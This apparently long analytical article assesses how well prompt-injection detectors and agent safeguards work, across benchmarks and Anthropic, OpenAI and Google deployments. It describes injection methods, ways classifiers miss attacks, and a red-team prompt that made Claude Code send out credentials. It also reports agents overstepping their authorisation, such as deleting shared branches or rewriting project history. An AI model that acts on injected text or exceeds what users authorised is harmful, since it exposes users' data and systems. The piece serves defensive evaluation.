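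The ordinary test is too easy because the source of a text often reveals whether it is an attack. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 contained only attacks or only harmless texts. One contained only harmless emails from the energy company Enron. A probe can learn that emails in this style are harmless without learning anything about attacks. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of new Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't.

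The 0.912 combines scores from 17 separately trained probes. Those scores may not be on the same scale, so combining them could account for some of the drop. But accuracy also dropped on each of the six datasets where Fomin could compare both kinds of test. These drops ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points, so a buyer cannot correct an advertised score by subtracting a standard amount.

Fomin also looked for the shortcuts themselves, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into features that each ideally represent one concept. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ when the probe trains on every dataset, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is missing. The feature's retention is

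$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A feature with a retention near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. A feature with a low retention depends on a particular dataset for its usefulness, so Fomin calls it a shortcut. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5. A cutoff of 0.3 would give 14%, and 0.7 would give 56%. With the Gemma 3 27B model, 44% of the top features were shortcuts at the 0.5 cutoff.

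These shortcuts may not cause the drop. When Fomin removed the 14 features, AUROC changed by only 0.1 points because other features made up for the loss. Clues to a text's source seem to be spread throughout the model's numbers, and a separate classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time. Seven standard remedies improved the results by at most 0.7 points.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin also tested three ready-made detectors against indirect attacks, which are injections hidden in material such as emails and tables. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of these attacks, Llama Guard 27.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to act as a judge, 7.1%.

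Some of these failures are unsurprising, because Meta built Llama Guard to recognise harmful content and Prompt Guard 2 to recognise explicit attempts to override instructions. The judge's result depended heavily on its prompt. In a further test of four prompts, it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect attacks, but the prompt that led it to catch 93% also made it flag 91.1% of harmless emails from one benchmark. With the best usable prompt, it caught 46% and flagged 3.5% of harmless texts. Fomin's probe caught 66.7% of indirect attacks in the main comparison, but it flagged 6.8% of harmless texts, compared with 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2.

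### The best detector on one benchmark

Fomin could leave out a dataset because he controlled the training. Someone choosing a finished detector cannot retrain it but can test it on several kinds of material, as Liu did with 15 detectors on three benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate agents. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. The third, BIPIA, inserts instructions into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

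AgentDojo and τ-bench come with the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model or any injection, so every output was certain to be harmless. Liu then planted an injection, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version.

The table shows the share of attacks that each of five detectors caught when Liu set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless texts. The last column shows false positives at the default threshold.

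| Detector | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |

PIGuard was the best of 15 detectors on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Liu compared the detectors' rankings across benchmarks using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, so a detector's rank on BIPIA did not help predict its rank on AgentDojo. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench, tau was 0.28.

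False positive rates were more consistent, with a tau of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. But the rates on ordinary writing did not reliably predict the rates on these benchmarks. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's.

The training data partly explains these results. PIGuard's public training set includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs and 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, though the latter appear only as short standalone prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks from its training set and 55.8% of the others. Training on an attack's wording evidently did not help PIGuard detect it in a different kind of document. Horizon-Labs trained on agent-style inputs. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attack texts in its training data, but the search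 could find only exact copies and may have missed paraphrases.

False positive rates can be much higher on long documents. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested detectors on synthetic long inputs for tasks such as reviewing papers and screening résumés. Prompt Guard 2, which flagged almost none of Liu's harmless tool outputs, flagged 41% to 95% of the harmless long inputs, depending on the task. DataSentinel, whose designers had measured a false positive rate close to zero, flagged 54% to 100%.

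### Harmless sentences with suspicious words

Asking whether you can ignore a warning in some code is harmless, but the question contains "ignore", a word common in attacks. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced NotInject, a test that measures how often detectors flag such sentences. The same paper introduced the detector now called PIGuard.

Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, and treated words that ranked much higher among the attacks as suspicious. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers removed words that had nothing to do with injections. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences with the remaining words, and people checked them. The resulting dataset, NotInject, has 339 sentences: 113 with one suspicious word, 113 with two and 113 with three.

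The table gives the share of each kind of text that a detector classified correctly.

| Detector | NotInject sentences | Other harmless texts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (original version) | 0.88% | 26.82% | 97.10% |
| Deepset | 5.31% | 34.06% | 91.50% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.64% | 86.20% | 48.60% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.61% | 90.89% | 53.19% |
| PIGuard | 87.32% | 85.74% | 77.39% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a detector | 86.73% | 90.78% | 79.10% |
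| Llama Guard 3 | 99.71% | 95.18% | 28.28% |

PromptGuard's 97.10% score on attacks is misleading because it also flagged all but three of the 339 harmless sentences in NotInject. Llama Guard 3 has the opposite problem. Its NotInject score is nearly perfect partly because it flags so little, and a program that never flagged anything would score 100% on that test.

PIGuard does well in all three columns, but its training data resembled the test data. Li and Liu fed every word and word fragment in the detector's vocabulary into an early version, one at a time, to see which ones it flagged. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the flagged items, and retrained the detector with them. This raised its NotInject score from 64.31% to 87.32%. The training data contained no NotInject sentences, but GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets in much the same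 way. PIGuard still raised many false alarms on Liu's tool outputs, which were not written to contain suspicious words.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a similar pattern in detectors they trained themselves. Adding specially written harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on test sentences of the same kind. It did much less for harmless prompts about security that Shire and Kim had taken from public collections. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of these public prompts. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

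Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three detector designs, and none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of at most 10% on the public prompts. They chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the false positive rates are not estimates for ordinary traffic. These rates are most relevant to companies whose staff often write about security.

Later detectors have done much better on NotInject. *CourtGuard* (2025) reports that general-purpose language models used as detectors passed more than 90% of the sentences, and Microsoft's Phi passed about 99%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models, which classify content as safe or unsafe. LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the sentences. Between sentences with one suspicious word and those with three, the share flagged rose from 0% to 3.54% for Qwen3Guard and from 1.77% to 10.62% for Granite.

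Scores on NotInject are now so high that it no longer separates the best detectors, and a low false positive rate can mean that a model does not check for injections. The test can still show whether a change to a detector causes more false positives. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adding one component to a detection system raised the number of wrongly flagged sentences from 3 to 13. The paper also reports a perfect F1 on its own benchmark of hidden injections, with the caveat that its developers built the benchmark knowing what the detectors measured.

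### When attacks are rare

Benchmarks often contain similar numbers of attacks and harmless texts, but a deployed agent reads mostly harmless ones. Suppose an agent reads 1,000,000 items, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless items.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless items | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

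Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of items are attacks, the detector catches a share $d$ of them and its false positive rate is $f$, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Catching every attack would barely help, because only 100 of 10,099 alarms would be real. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would help much more, making about 8% of alarms real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%.

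Stefan Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and Its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) about intrusion detection systems, which watch computers and networks for break-ins. Break-ins are so rare among the events such a system examines that its false alarm rate limits its usefulness more than the share of break-ins it catches does. Shire and Kim credit Jacob and colleagues with the same point about injection detectors.

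The rate of one attack in 10,000 items is invented, and the true rate depends on the setting. Khodayari and colleagues found injections at about eight in every million web addresses. At that rate, an even smaller share of alarms would be real. The rate could be much higher in the inbox of someone attackers are targeting.

The detector in the example is useful if a person reviews the flagged items, because the reviewer reads 1% of the items and finds 90% of the attacks. If the system silently drops every flagged item, it loses 9,999 harmless items to stop 90 attacks, some of which would have failed anyway. *BASIS* (2026) points out that most detectors judge whether a text contains an injection, not whether the particular model would follow it. If the agent would have followed one in ten of the 90, dropping all 10,089 flagged items prevented nine successful attacks.

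### How many harmless samples a low rate needs

Testing for very low false positive rates takes a lot of harmless text. Suppose a detector's true false positive rate is $f$ and the test uses $n$ independent harmless samples. The chance of seeing no false alarm at all is $(1-f)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs enough samples that a detector with a rate of 0.1% would pass without a false alarm at most 5% of the time:

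$$(1-0.001)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

So the claim needs about 3,000 harmless samples with no false alarms. With one false alarm, it needs about 4,700. In general, $n$ samples with no false alarms support a rate below roughly $3/n$, so supporting the 0.009% in the example above would take about 33,000 samples.

LLaDA-Guard's perfect score on the 339 NotInject sentences therefore supports only the claim that its false-positive rate is below about 0.9% for sentences of that kind. By coincidence, Liu's set of clean AgentDojo outputs also has 339 items, so the same limit applies to Horizon-Labs' 0.0% rate. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of 1,533 harmless τ-bench outputs, which supports a rate below about 0.2%.

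Even these limits are optimistic because they assume independent samples. Liu's 339 outputs came from only 97 tasks, and many outputs from the same tool look alike. A thousand nearly identical confirmation messages contain little more information than one. The calculation also applies only to the kind of text in the sample, as the results for Prompt Guard 2 on long documents show.

### When catching the attack stops the work

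Suppose a detector flags a hotel review that contains an injection, and the system discards the whole list of reviews. The attack fails, but the agent can no longer recommend a hotel. A test that counts only caught attacks and false alarms records this as a success.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, measured this cost in AgentDojo while testing their own method of the same name, which trains an agent to ignore injections but still use the information around them. For comparison, they put several existing defences around an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The table gives the results under ChatInject, an attack that imitates the formatting a chat model uses to separate speakers. There were 420 attacked cases and 97 tasks without an attack.

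| Defence | Attacks succeeding | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| PromptGuard | 0.24% | 16.19% | 63.92% |
| PIGuard | 1.43% | 30.95% | 63.92% |
| DataSentinel | 30.24% | 25.00% | 57.73% |
| CaMeL | 0.95% | 33.81% | 57.73% |
| PIPETTE | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

PromptGuard let only one of the 420 attacks succeed, the best security result in the table, and it didn't impair the agent's work when there was no attack. But under attack the agent completed only 68 of the 420 tasks, compared with 134 when it had no defence. He et al. attribute the drop to the system discarding any tool output that the detector flags, including the parts the agent needs.

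If the agent stops whenever a detector flags an injection, an attacker who only wants to stop the task could plant an obvious one in a document the agent must read. A lower false positive rate would not help, because the detector would be right to flag the injection.

The size of the loss depends on the agent. With Llama 3.1 8B, PromptGuard reduced the share of tasks completed under the same attack from 16.67% to 13.57%, a smaller loss partly because the undefended agent completed so few. A system that removed only the flagged passage might also lose less. PIPETTE's designers reported its much better figure themselves, though they trained the agent on a different benchmark from the one they tested it on.

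### Thousands of attacks with few ideas

Even a large collection of attacks can be a weak test, because the attacks may all be versions of the same trick. He and colleagues found this with RL-Hammer and PISmith, two programs that developers use to generate injections for training. Each program trains a language model by rewarding it when its injection fools an agent.

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of 560 training cases and collected 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and collected 4,282. He et al. then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the agent on each collection, and attacked both copies with three new methods. The most effective method succeeded in 47.5% of cases against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% against the other. Training on PISmith's collection also gave the worse result in two of the three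 other combinations of model and training method.

To measure variety, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each injection redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a short list of recurring strategies. Another model rated, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a set of ChatInject attacks that the programs had not produced. If a program kept finding new strategies, its rating should have risen as its injections accumulated. RL-Hammer's rating levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell after an early point. PIPETTE, which rewards the attacking program for strategies not yet on the list, later reached about 0.60.

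Both programs had also received rewards for variety, but these were based on differences in wording, so the attacking model could earn them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

The evidence that a lack of variety caused the weaker training is only suggestive. The comparison used just 40 test cases, all chosen because simpler attacks had already worked on them, and nobody checked the variety ratings against human judgement. He et al. do not claim that variety is the only cause. The experiment was about training agents, not testing detectors, but a test set built the same way would have a similar weakness, because a detector that recognised one strategy could catch thousands of attacks that use it and still miss a different strategy. Liu's 584 τ-bench attacks, for example, reuse 62 attack texts, so Horizon-Labs' 100% is less conclusive than it would be with 584 different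 texts.

### What an informative evaluation would report

Liu recommends testing a detector on the agent's own tool outputs, reporting how many attacks it catches at a low false positive rate, and checking what data the detector was trained on. A company can measure false positives with little effort by saving a few thousand tool outputs from ordinary work, running the detector on them and having someone read whatever it flags. The company should report the number of outputs, how many different tasks they came from, and the highest false positive rate consistent with the result.

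The threshold needs to be fixed before the final test. Liu set each threshold using the same harmless texts that later counted towards the test score, which favours the detectors, as Liu acknowledges. The best threshold can also vary between training runs. Shire and Kim trained one detector design five times, and the threshold that worked best on their tuning data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

Evaluations should report attack results separately for each source and strategy, and include at least one source absent from the detector's training data. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use websites, found that detection varied substantially between kinds of attack and was generally better when the injection contained explicit instructions. An average over all attacks therefore depends on how many explicit ones the testers included. Evaluations should also include an attacker who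 revises failed injections, as in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

Finally, testers need to run the whole agent and record, for each attacked case, both whether it completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. An agent can do the task and carry out the attack in the same run, so separate totals may not show how often it completed the task safely. He and colleagues tested a defence called SecOPD on 40 cases with the model Qwen3.6-27B. Under the stronger of two adaptive attacks, the agent completed the user's task in 37 cases and carried out the attack in 12. These totals mean it completed the task safely in somewhere between 25 and 28 cases.

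## Classifiers as one layer in deployed agents

Companies that sell agents rarely rely on a classifier alone. Their products also have a model trained to resist injections, fixed limits on files and network traffic, and sometimes a person who approves actions. The classifier's value in such a product depends on how much harm it prevents that the other defenses would not. Anthropic publishes more figures on these defenses than most developers, but few of those figures separate the classifier's effect from the rest.

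### Inspecting text before the agent reads it

The best argument for a classifier is that it can catch an injection before the agent acts on it, when the attack may be hard to spot afterwards. In May 2026, Anthropic gave the example of a connector that lets an agent read projects on GitHub. A genuine connector that passes every malware check can still deliver a project description in which a stranger has planted an injection. If the injection works, the agent sends private data out through a tool it has permission to use, and the log shows a successful, authorised call that looks like any other. Anthropic therefore inspects tool results as they arrive, although this adds delay and misses some attacks.

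In Claude Code and Claude Cowork, tool calls go through proxies that enforce the network and file rules. The proxies can also pass the text a tool returns to a classifier before the agent reads it. A small, fast model is enough for this, because it doesn't have to do the agent's reasoning.

This is a good argument against relying on logs. It is weaker against an egress rule, which also acts before any data leaves and doesn't need to recognise the attack. But an agent has to be able to write somewhere, and the leaks through approved destinations show that data can still get out that way.

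According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when the classifier flags a tool result, the software leaves the text in place and adds a warning that tells the agent to treat it as suspect and follow the user's request. A false alarm therefore does little harm, whereas the PromptGuard setup that He and colleagues tested discarded the whole tool output. But a correct alarm also leaves the injection in the agent's context, so the protection depends on the model heeding the warning. Neither source reports what share of injections the classifier catches.

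Anthropic also expects to need such classifiers at the start of each session. Agents increasingly keep notes and memory files between sessions, and an injection in one of these files loads again every time the agent starts.

### Judging the action instead of the text

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every command and file change, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a second classifier, which judges what the agent is about to do.

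Its main target is overeager behaviour, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. Anthropic's incident log includes a case with no attacker, in which a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code) and it deleted branches on the shared server.

Auto mode allows file reading and edits inside the project without consulting the classifier. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer, unless a narrow rule set by the user already allows them. It is a general-purpose language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic describes, and receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

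Anthropic removes tool results from the classifier's input so that injected text can't reach it directly. It also removes the agent's explanations, which might cause the classifier to label a dangerous action as safe. Suppose a file contains an instruction to upload the project's passwords for "validation". The classifier never receives the file, but it can detect that the user didn't ask for the upload. However, it can't determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

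The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length about the actions the first flagged and can allow them.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

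The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. Anthropic says auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, based on the 17% miss rate. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. As with the paired emails, the difficulty is determining what the user has authorised, even though this classifier has the user's messages. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's prompt, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

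A test built around unclear consent gave much worse results. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the testers put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side and examined 253 actions. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 overreaching actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones (19.8%). Auto mode allows some actions without consulting the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions it did judge. This secondhand summary is weak evidence for the exact figures, but the worse results fit Anthropic's own explanation of the misses.

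### Auto mode against human approval

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. It is a clear improvement for users who had turned off all approval requests, because it makes their checks stricter. Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for users who read every request carefully, whose checks it loosens.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that few people belong to the careful group. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more detail on the study in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Their refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with confirmation fatigue.

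The commands in that study were plainly dangerous, so the 89% is weak evidence about cases where consent is unclear. Data from real use covers a wider range of cases. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Anthropic did not assign people to the two modes at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

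Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of all attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, so it had not simply learned the examples.

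Anthropic also cites Gusto, a customer where about 10% of sessions include a blocked action, as evidence that auto mode is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 of them has a chance of $1 - 0.996^{26}$, or about 10%, of at least one false alarm. Long coding sessions can easily have that many. Each false alarm does little harm, though, because Claude receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way to do the task.

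Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps.

### From one attempt to a hundred

Anthropic says that single attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. After 100 adaptive attempts, the rate was 5 to 6%.

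If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $k = 100$, this gives about 9.5%. The table compares this formula with measured results for Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and are for the model operating a graphical interface without added safeguards.

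| Model | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

Rounding could explain the whole gap for Opus 4.7. A true rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1%, and the formula gives 5.4% for a rate of 0.055%. Rounding can't explain the gap between 99.2% and 63% for Opus 4.5.

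The more general reason is that attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a benchmark has 100 scenarios. In 92 of them the attack never works, and in the other eight each attempt has a 1.25% chance of success. The average success rate for a single attempt is 0.1%. After 100 attempts, each of the eight has a 71.6% chance of having been attacked successfully at least once, so the expected share of scenarios with a successful attack is 5.7%. Repeat successes in the same scenario don't raise that share, and more attempts don't help with the other 92. The formula therefore overstates the result whenever the chance of success varies between scenarios but stays the same from one attempt to the next.

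Adaptation has the opposite effect, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on later attempts, as Jain and colleagues found. When the measured result is below the formula's, adaptation may still have helped, but the differences between scenarios had a larger effect.

Neither the single-attempt rate nor the formula can therefore replace testing a deployed agent with many attempts. The average can also hide a lasting weakness. A company whose agent does one of the eight vulnerable tasks every day faces a risk far above 5.7%.

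These rates also don't measure how much a classifier contributes. Anthropic presents the Opus 4.7 result as evidence for its model-level defences in general, which include training and system prompts as well as classifiers.

### The difference that added safeguards make

To find out what the safeguards contribute, a tester has to run the same attacks on the same model with and without them. Anthropic did this for Claude's browser extension. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and the table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded.

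| Model | No added safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards stopped between 80% and 86% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The earlier safeguards stopped only 5% of such attacks against Opus 4.5, so having safeguards does not guarantee protection. The figures count attempts rather than environments, so the attacker may eventually have succeeded in many more than 1.4% of the environments. They also measure the safeguards together and don't show how much the classifier contributed.

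How much safeguards help depends on the task and the attacker's persistence. In the graphical interface test of Opus 4.6, safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. For Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, VentureBeat reports that they reduced an adaptive attacker's success rate on single attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%.

Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust to injections than Opus 4.7, but says that its safeguards outside the model closed the gap in practice. A company can update a classifier much faster than it can train a new model, so it can use the classifier to compensate when a new model is worse in one respect.

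Newer models leave fewer attacks for safeguards to stop. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If Anthropic ran the test without safeguards, there were no successful attacks left for them to stop. If it ran the test with safeguards, the result doesn't show how many attacks they stopped. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true success rate of about 2% for scenarios of that kind. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test it reports, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

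The same problem affects Anthropic's main result for auto mode against injections. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, but the average success rate was only 0.09% without auto mode or any other added safeguard. If that average covers 720 attempts on each of the three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160. The difference between two and zero is far too small to show that auto mode helped.

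### OpenAI's reviewer and Google's layers

The clearest evidence for an added check in the Trajectory Labs test comes from Auto-review, a permission mode in OpenAI's Codex. When Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review stopped about 69% of the attacks that would have worked.

The test was static, because Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and did not revise them for Codex. An attacker who targeted Auto-review directly would probably do better. The test also used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection instead of Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

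Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a similar arrangement with more layers. In its example, a user asks Gemini to find out why an electricity bill was so high. Gemini reads old emails, hands the browser to the user to sign in to the supplier's website, and then downloads statements from it. Classifiers scan the emails and pages before they reach the part of the system that plans. The model is also supposed to treat them as information, not instructions. Google adds fixed rules on which addresses Gemini can open or send information to because, it says, no detector catches every injection.

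Two further checks examine what Gemini does. Policy Guardian covers commands and file changes. Fixed rules let routine operations through quickly, and a language model judges the unclear ones against the user's request and the session's history. The Action Safety Agent covers actions on websites and in connected apps. It compares the exact action proposed with the user's request and the steps so far. If the consequences are serious, it asks the user to confirm, even when the user has chosen "Always allow" for that site.

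Google says its security teams tested the whole system by planting injections in documents, emails and web pages. Its post gives no attack success or false positive rates, with or without any of the layers. The design is sensible in theory, but outsiders cannot tell from the post whether the classifiers stop most attacks or only a few that the fixed rules would have stopped anyway.

### The prompt an employee pasted

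No check on incoming text could have helped in Anthropic's internal exercise of February 2026. A researcher posing as a collaborator emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, and Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs.

A classifier that inspects tool results never examines such a prompt, because the user supplies it. A classifier that compares the agent's actions with the user's request finds that they match. Anthropic says there was "nothing anomalous" to catch, and that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. The prompt's origin exposed the attack, but that information was in the employee's mailbox, not in anything Claude received.

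Anthropic names two fixed controls that would have worked, one on outgoing traffic and one on which files Claude can read. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why an agent needs both. A hijacked agent can send out any secret it can read if its network access isn't limited, and if its file access isn't limited, it can change the system in ways that let it escape the network limits.

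Claude Code's sandbox can ask the user whether to allow a new network destination, and an employee who had just pasted the prompt in good faith might well have said yes. Only a network rule that the employee couldn't override would have been dependable. Anthropic says the sandbox allows reading by default and mainly restricts writing, so the credentials folder would have needed its own read restriction.

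A stronger option is to keep the credentials out of the agent's environment, so that neither a malicious prompt nor a deceived user can make the agent send them. The web version of Claude Code does this for code repositories. Claude works with a limited credential, and a proxy outside the sandbox checks each request before attaching the real one.

Anthropic's claim that a classifier had nothing to catch applies to classifiers that judge by the user's intent. By August 2026, auto mode also had "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier should refuse even if the user asks for them. One is sending secrets to an outside address, for which the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Such a rule could have stopped the pasted prompt, because it doesn't depend on who gave the instruction. But a model must still recognise that a command sends secrets outside, and the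 two-stage classifier missed 5.7% of the synthetic thefts. Anthropic's August account does not report repeating the exercise with hard denies in place.

When staff discussed the exercise's working prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The prompt could now act as an injection on any of those agents. The team added a marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

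### Whether 95% is a failing grade

Willison has long objected to products that claim to catch 95% of injections, because in security 95% is a failing grade. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the attacker is more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts and has a 99.4% chance within 100. Real attempts aren't independent, as the Claude results show, but measured success rates still rise steeply with repeated attempts.

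A 95% catch rate is also easy to misread as a 95% chance that each user is safe. Suppose an attacker sends the same injection to 10,000 inboxes that use the same detector. The detector will give every copy nearly the same score, so it will probably stop nearly all of them or nearly none. An attacker who tests drafts in advance can choose one from the 5% that the detector misses.

Anthropic argues that a classifier "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable", since many users would otherwise have no check at all. Google builds each layer on the assumption that another may miss something. Anthropic also says auto mode's two classifiers are stronger together, because an injection has to get past the first and then make the agent do something that the second, which never reads the injection, accepts as what the user wanted.

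This is a better argument for layers than multiplying their miss rates, because wording that makes the first classifier miss an attack can't directly affect the second. But some attacks can get past both, such as a false account number on a bill that the user has asked the agent to pay.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating accidents and attacks as the same problem. Unlike an attacker, an overeager agent isn't looking for the classifier's weak points, so if auto mode catches 83% of overeager actions, it prevents roughly that share of the accidents, a large benefit with small drawbacks. Retries reduce this protection somewhat, because Claude looks for another route after a refusal, and auto mode hands control back to the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If Claude tried three equally dangerous actions and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through,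 there would be a 43% chance that at least one did. This is a pessimistic case, because Anthropic tells Claude not to work around a refusal.

Willison's objection is right about any harm that only the classifier prevents when the attacker is deliberate, but it isn't a reason to avoid adding a classifier to limits that stay in force. Anthropic accepts this in principle. It describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one", and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. But the sandbox and auto mode are separate features of Claude Code, and a user can run auto mode without the sandbox. In that case, only the model and the classifiers can stop a command that sends credentials to a stranger's server.
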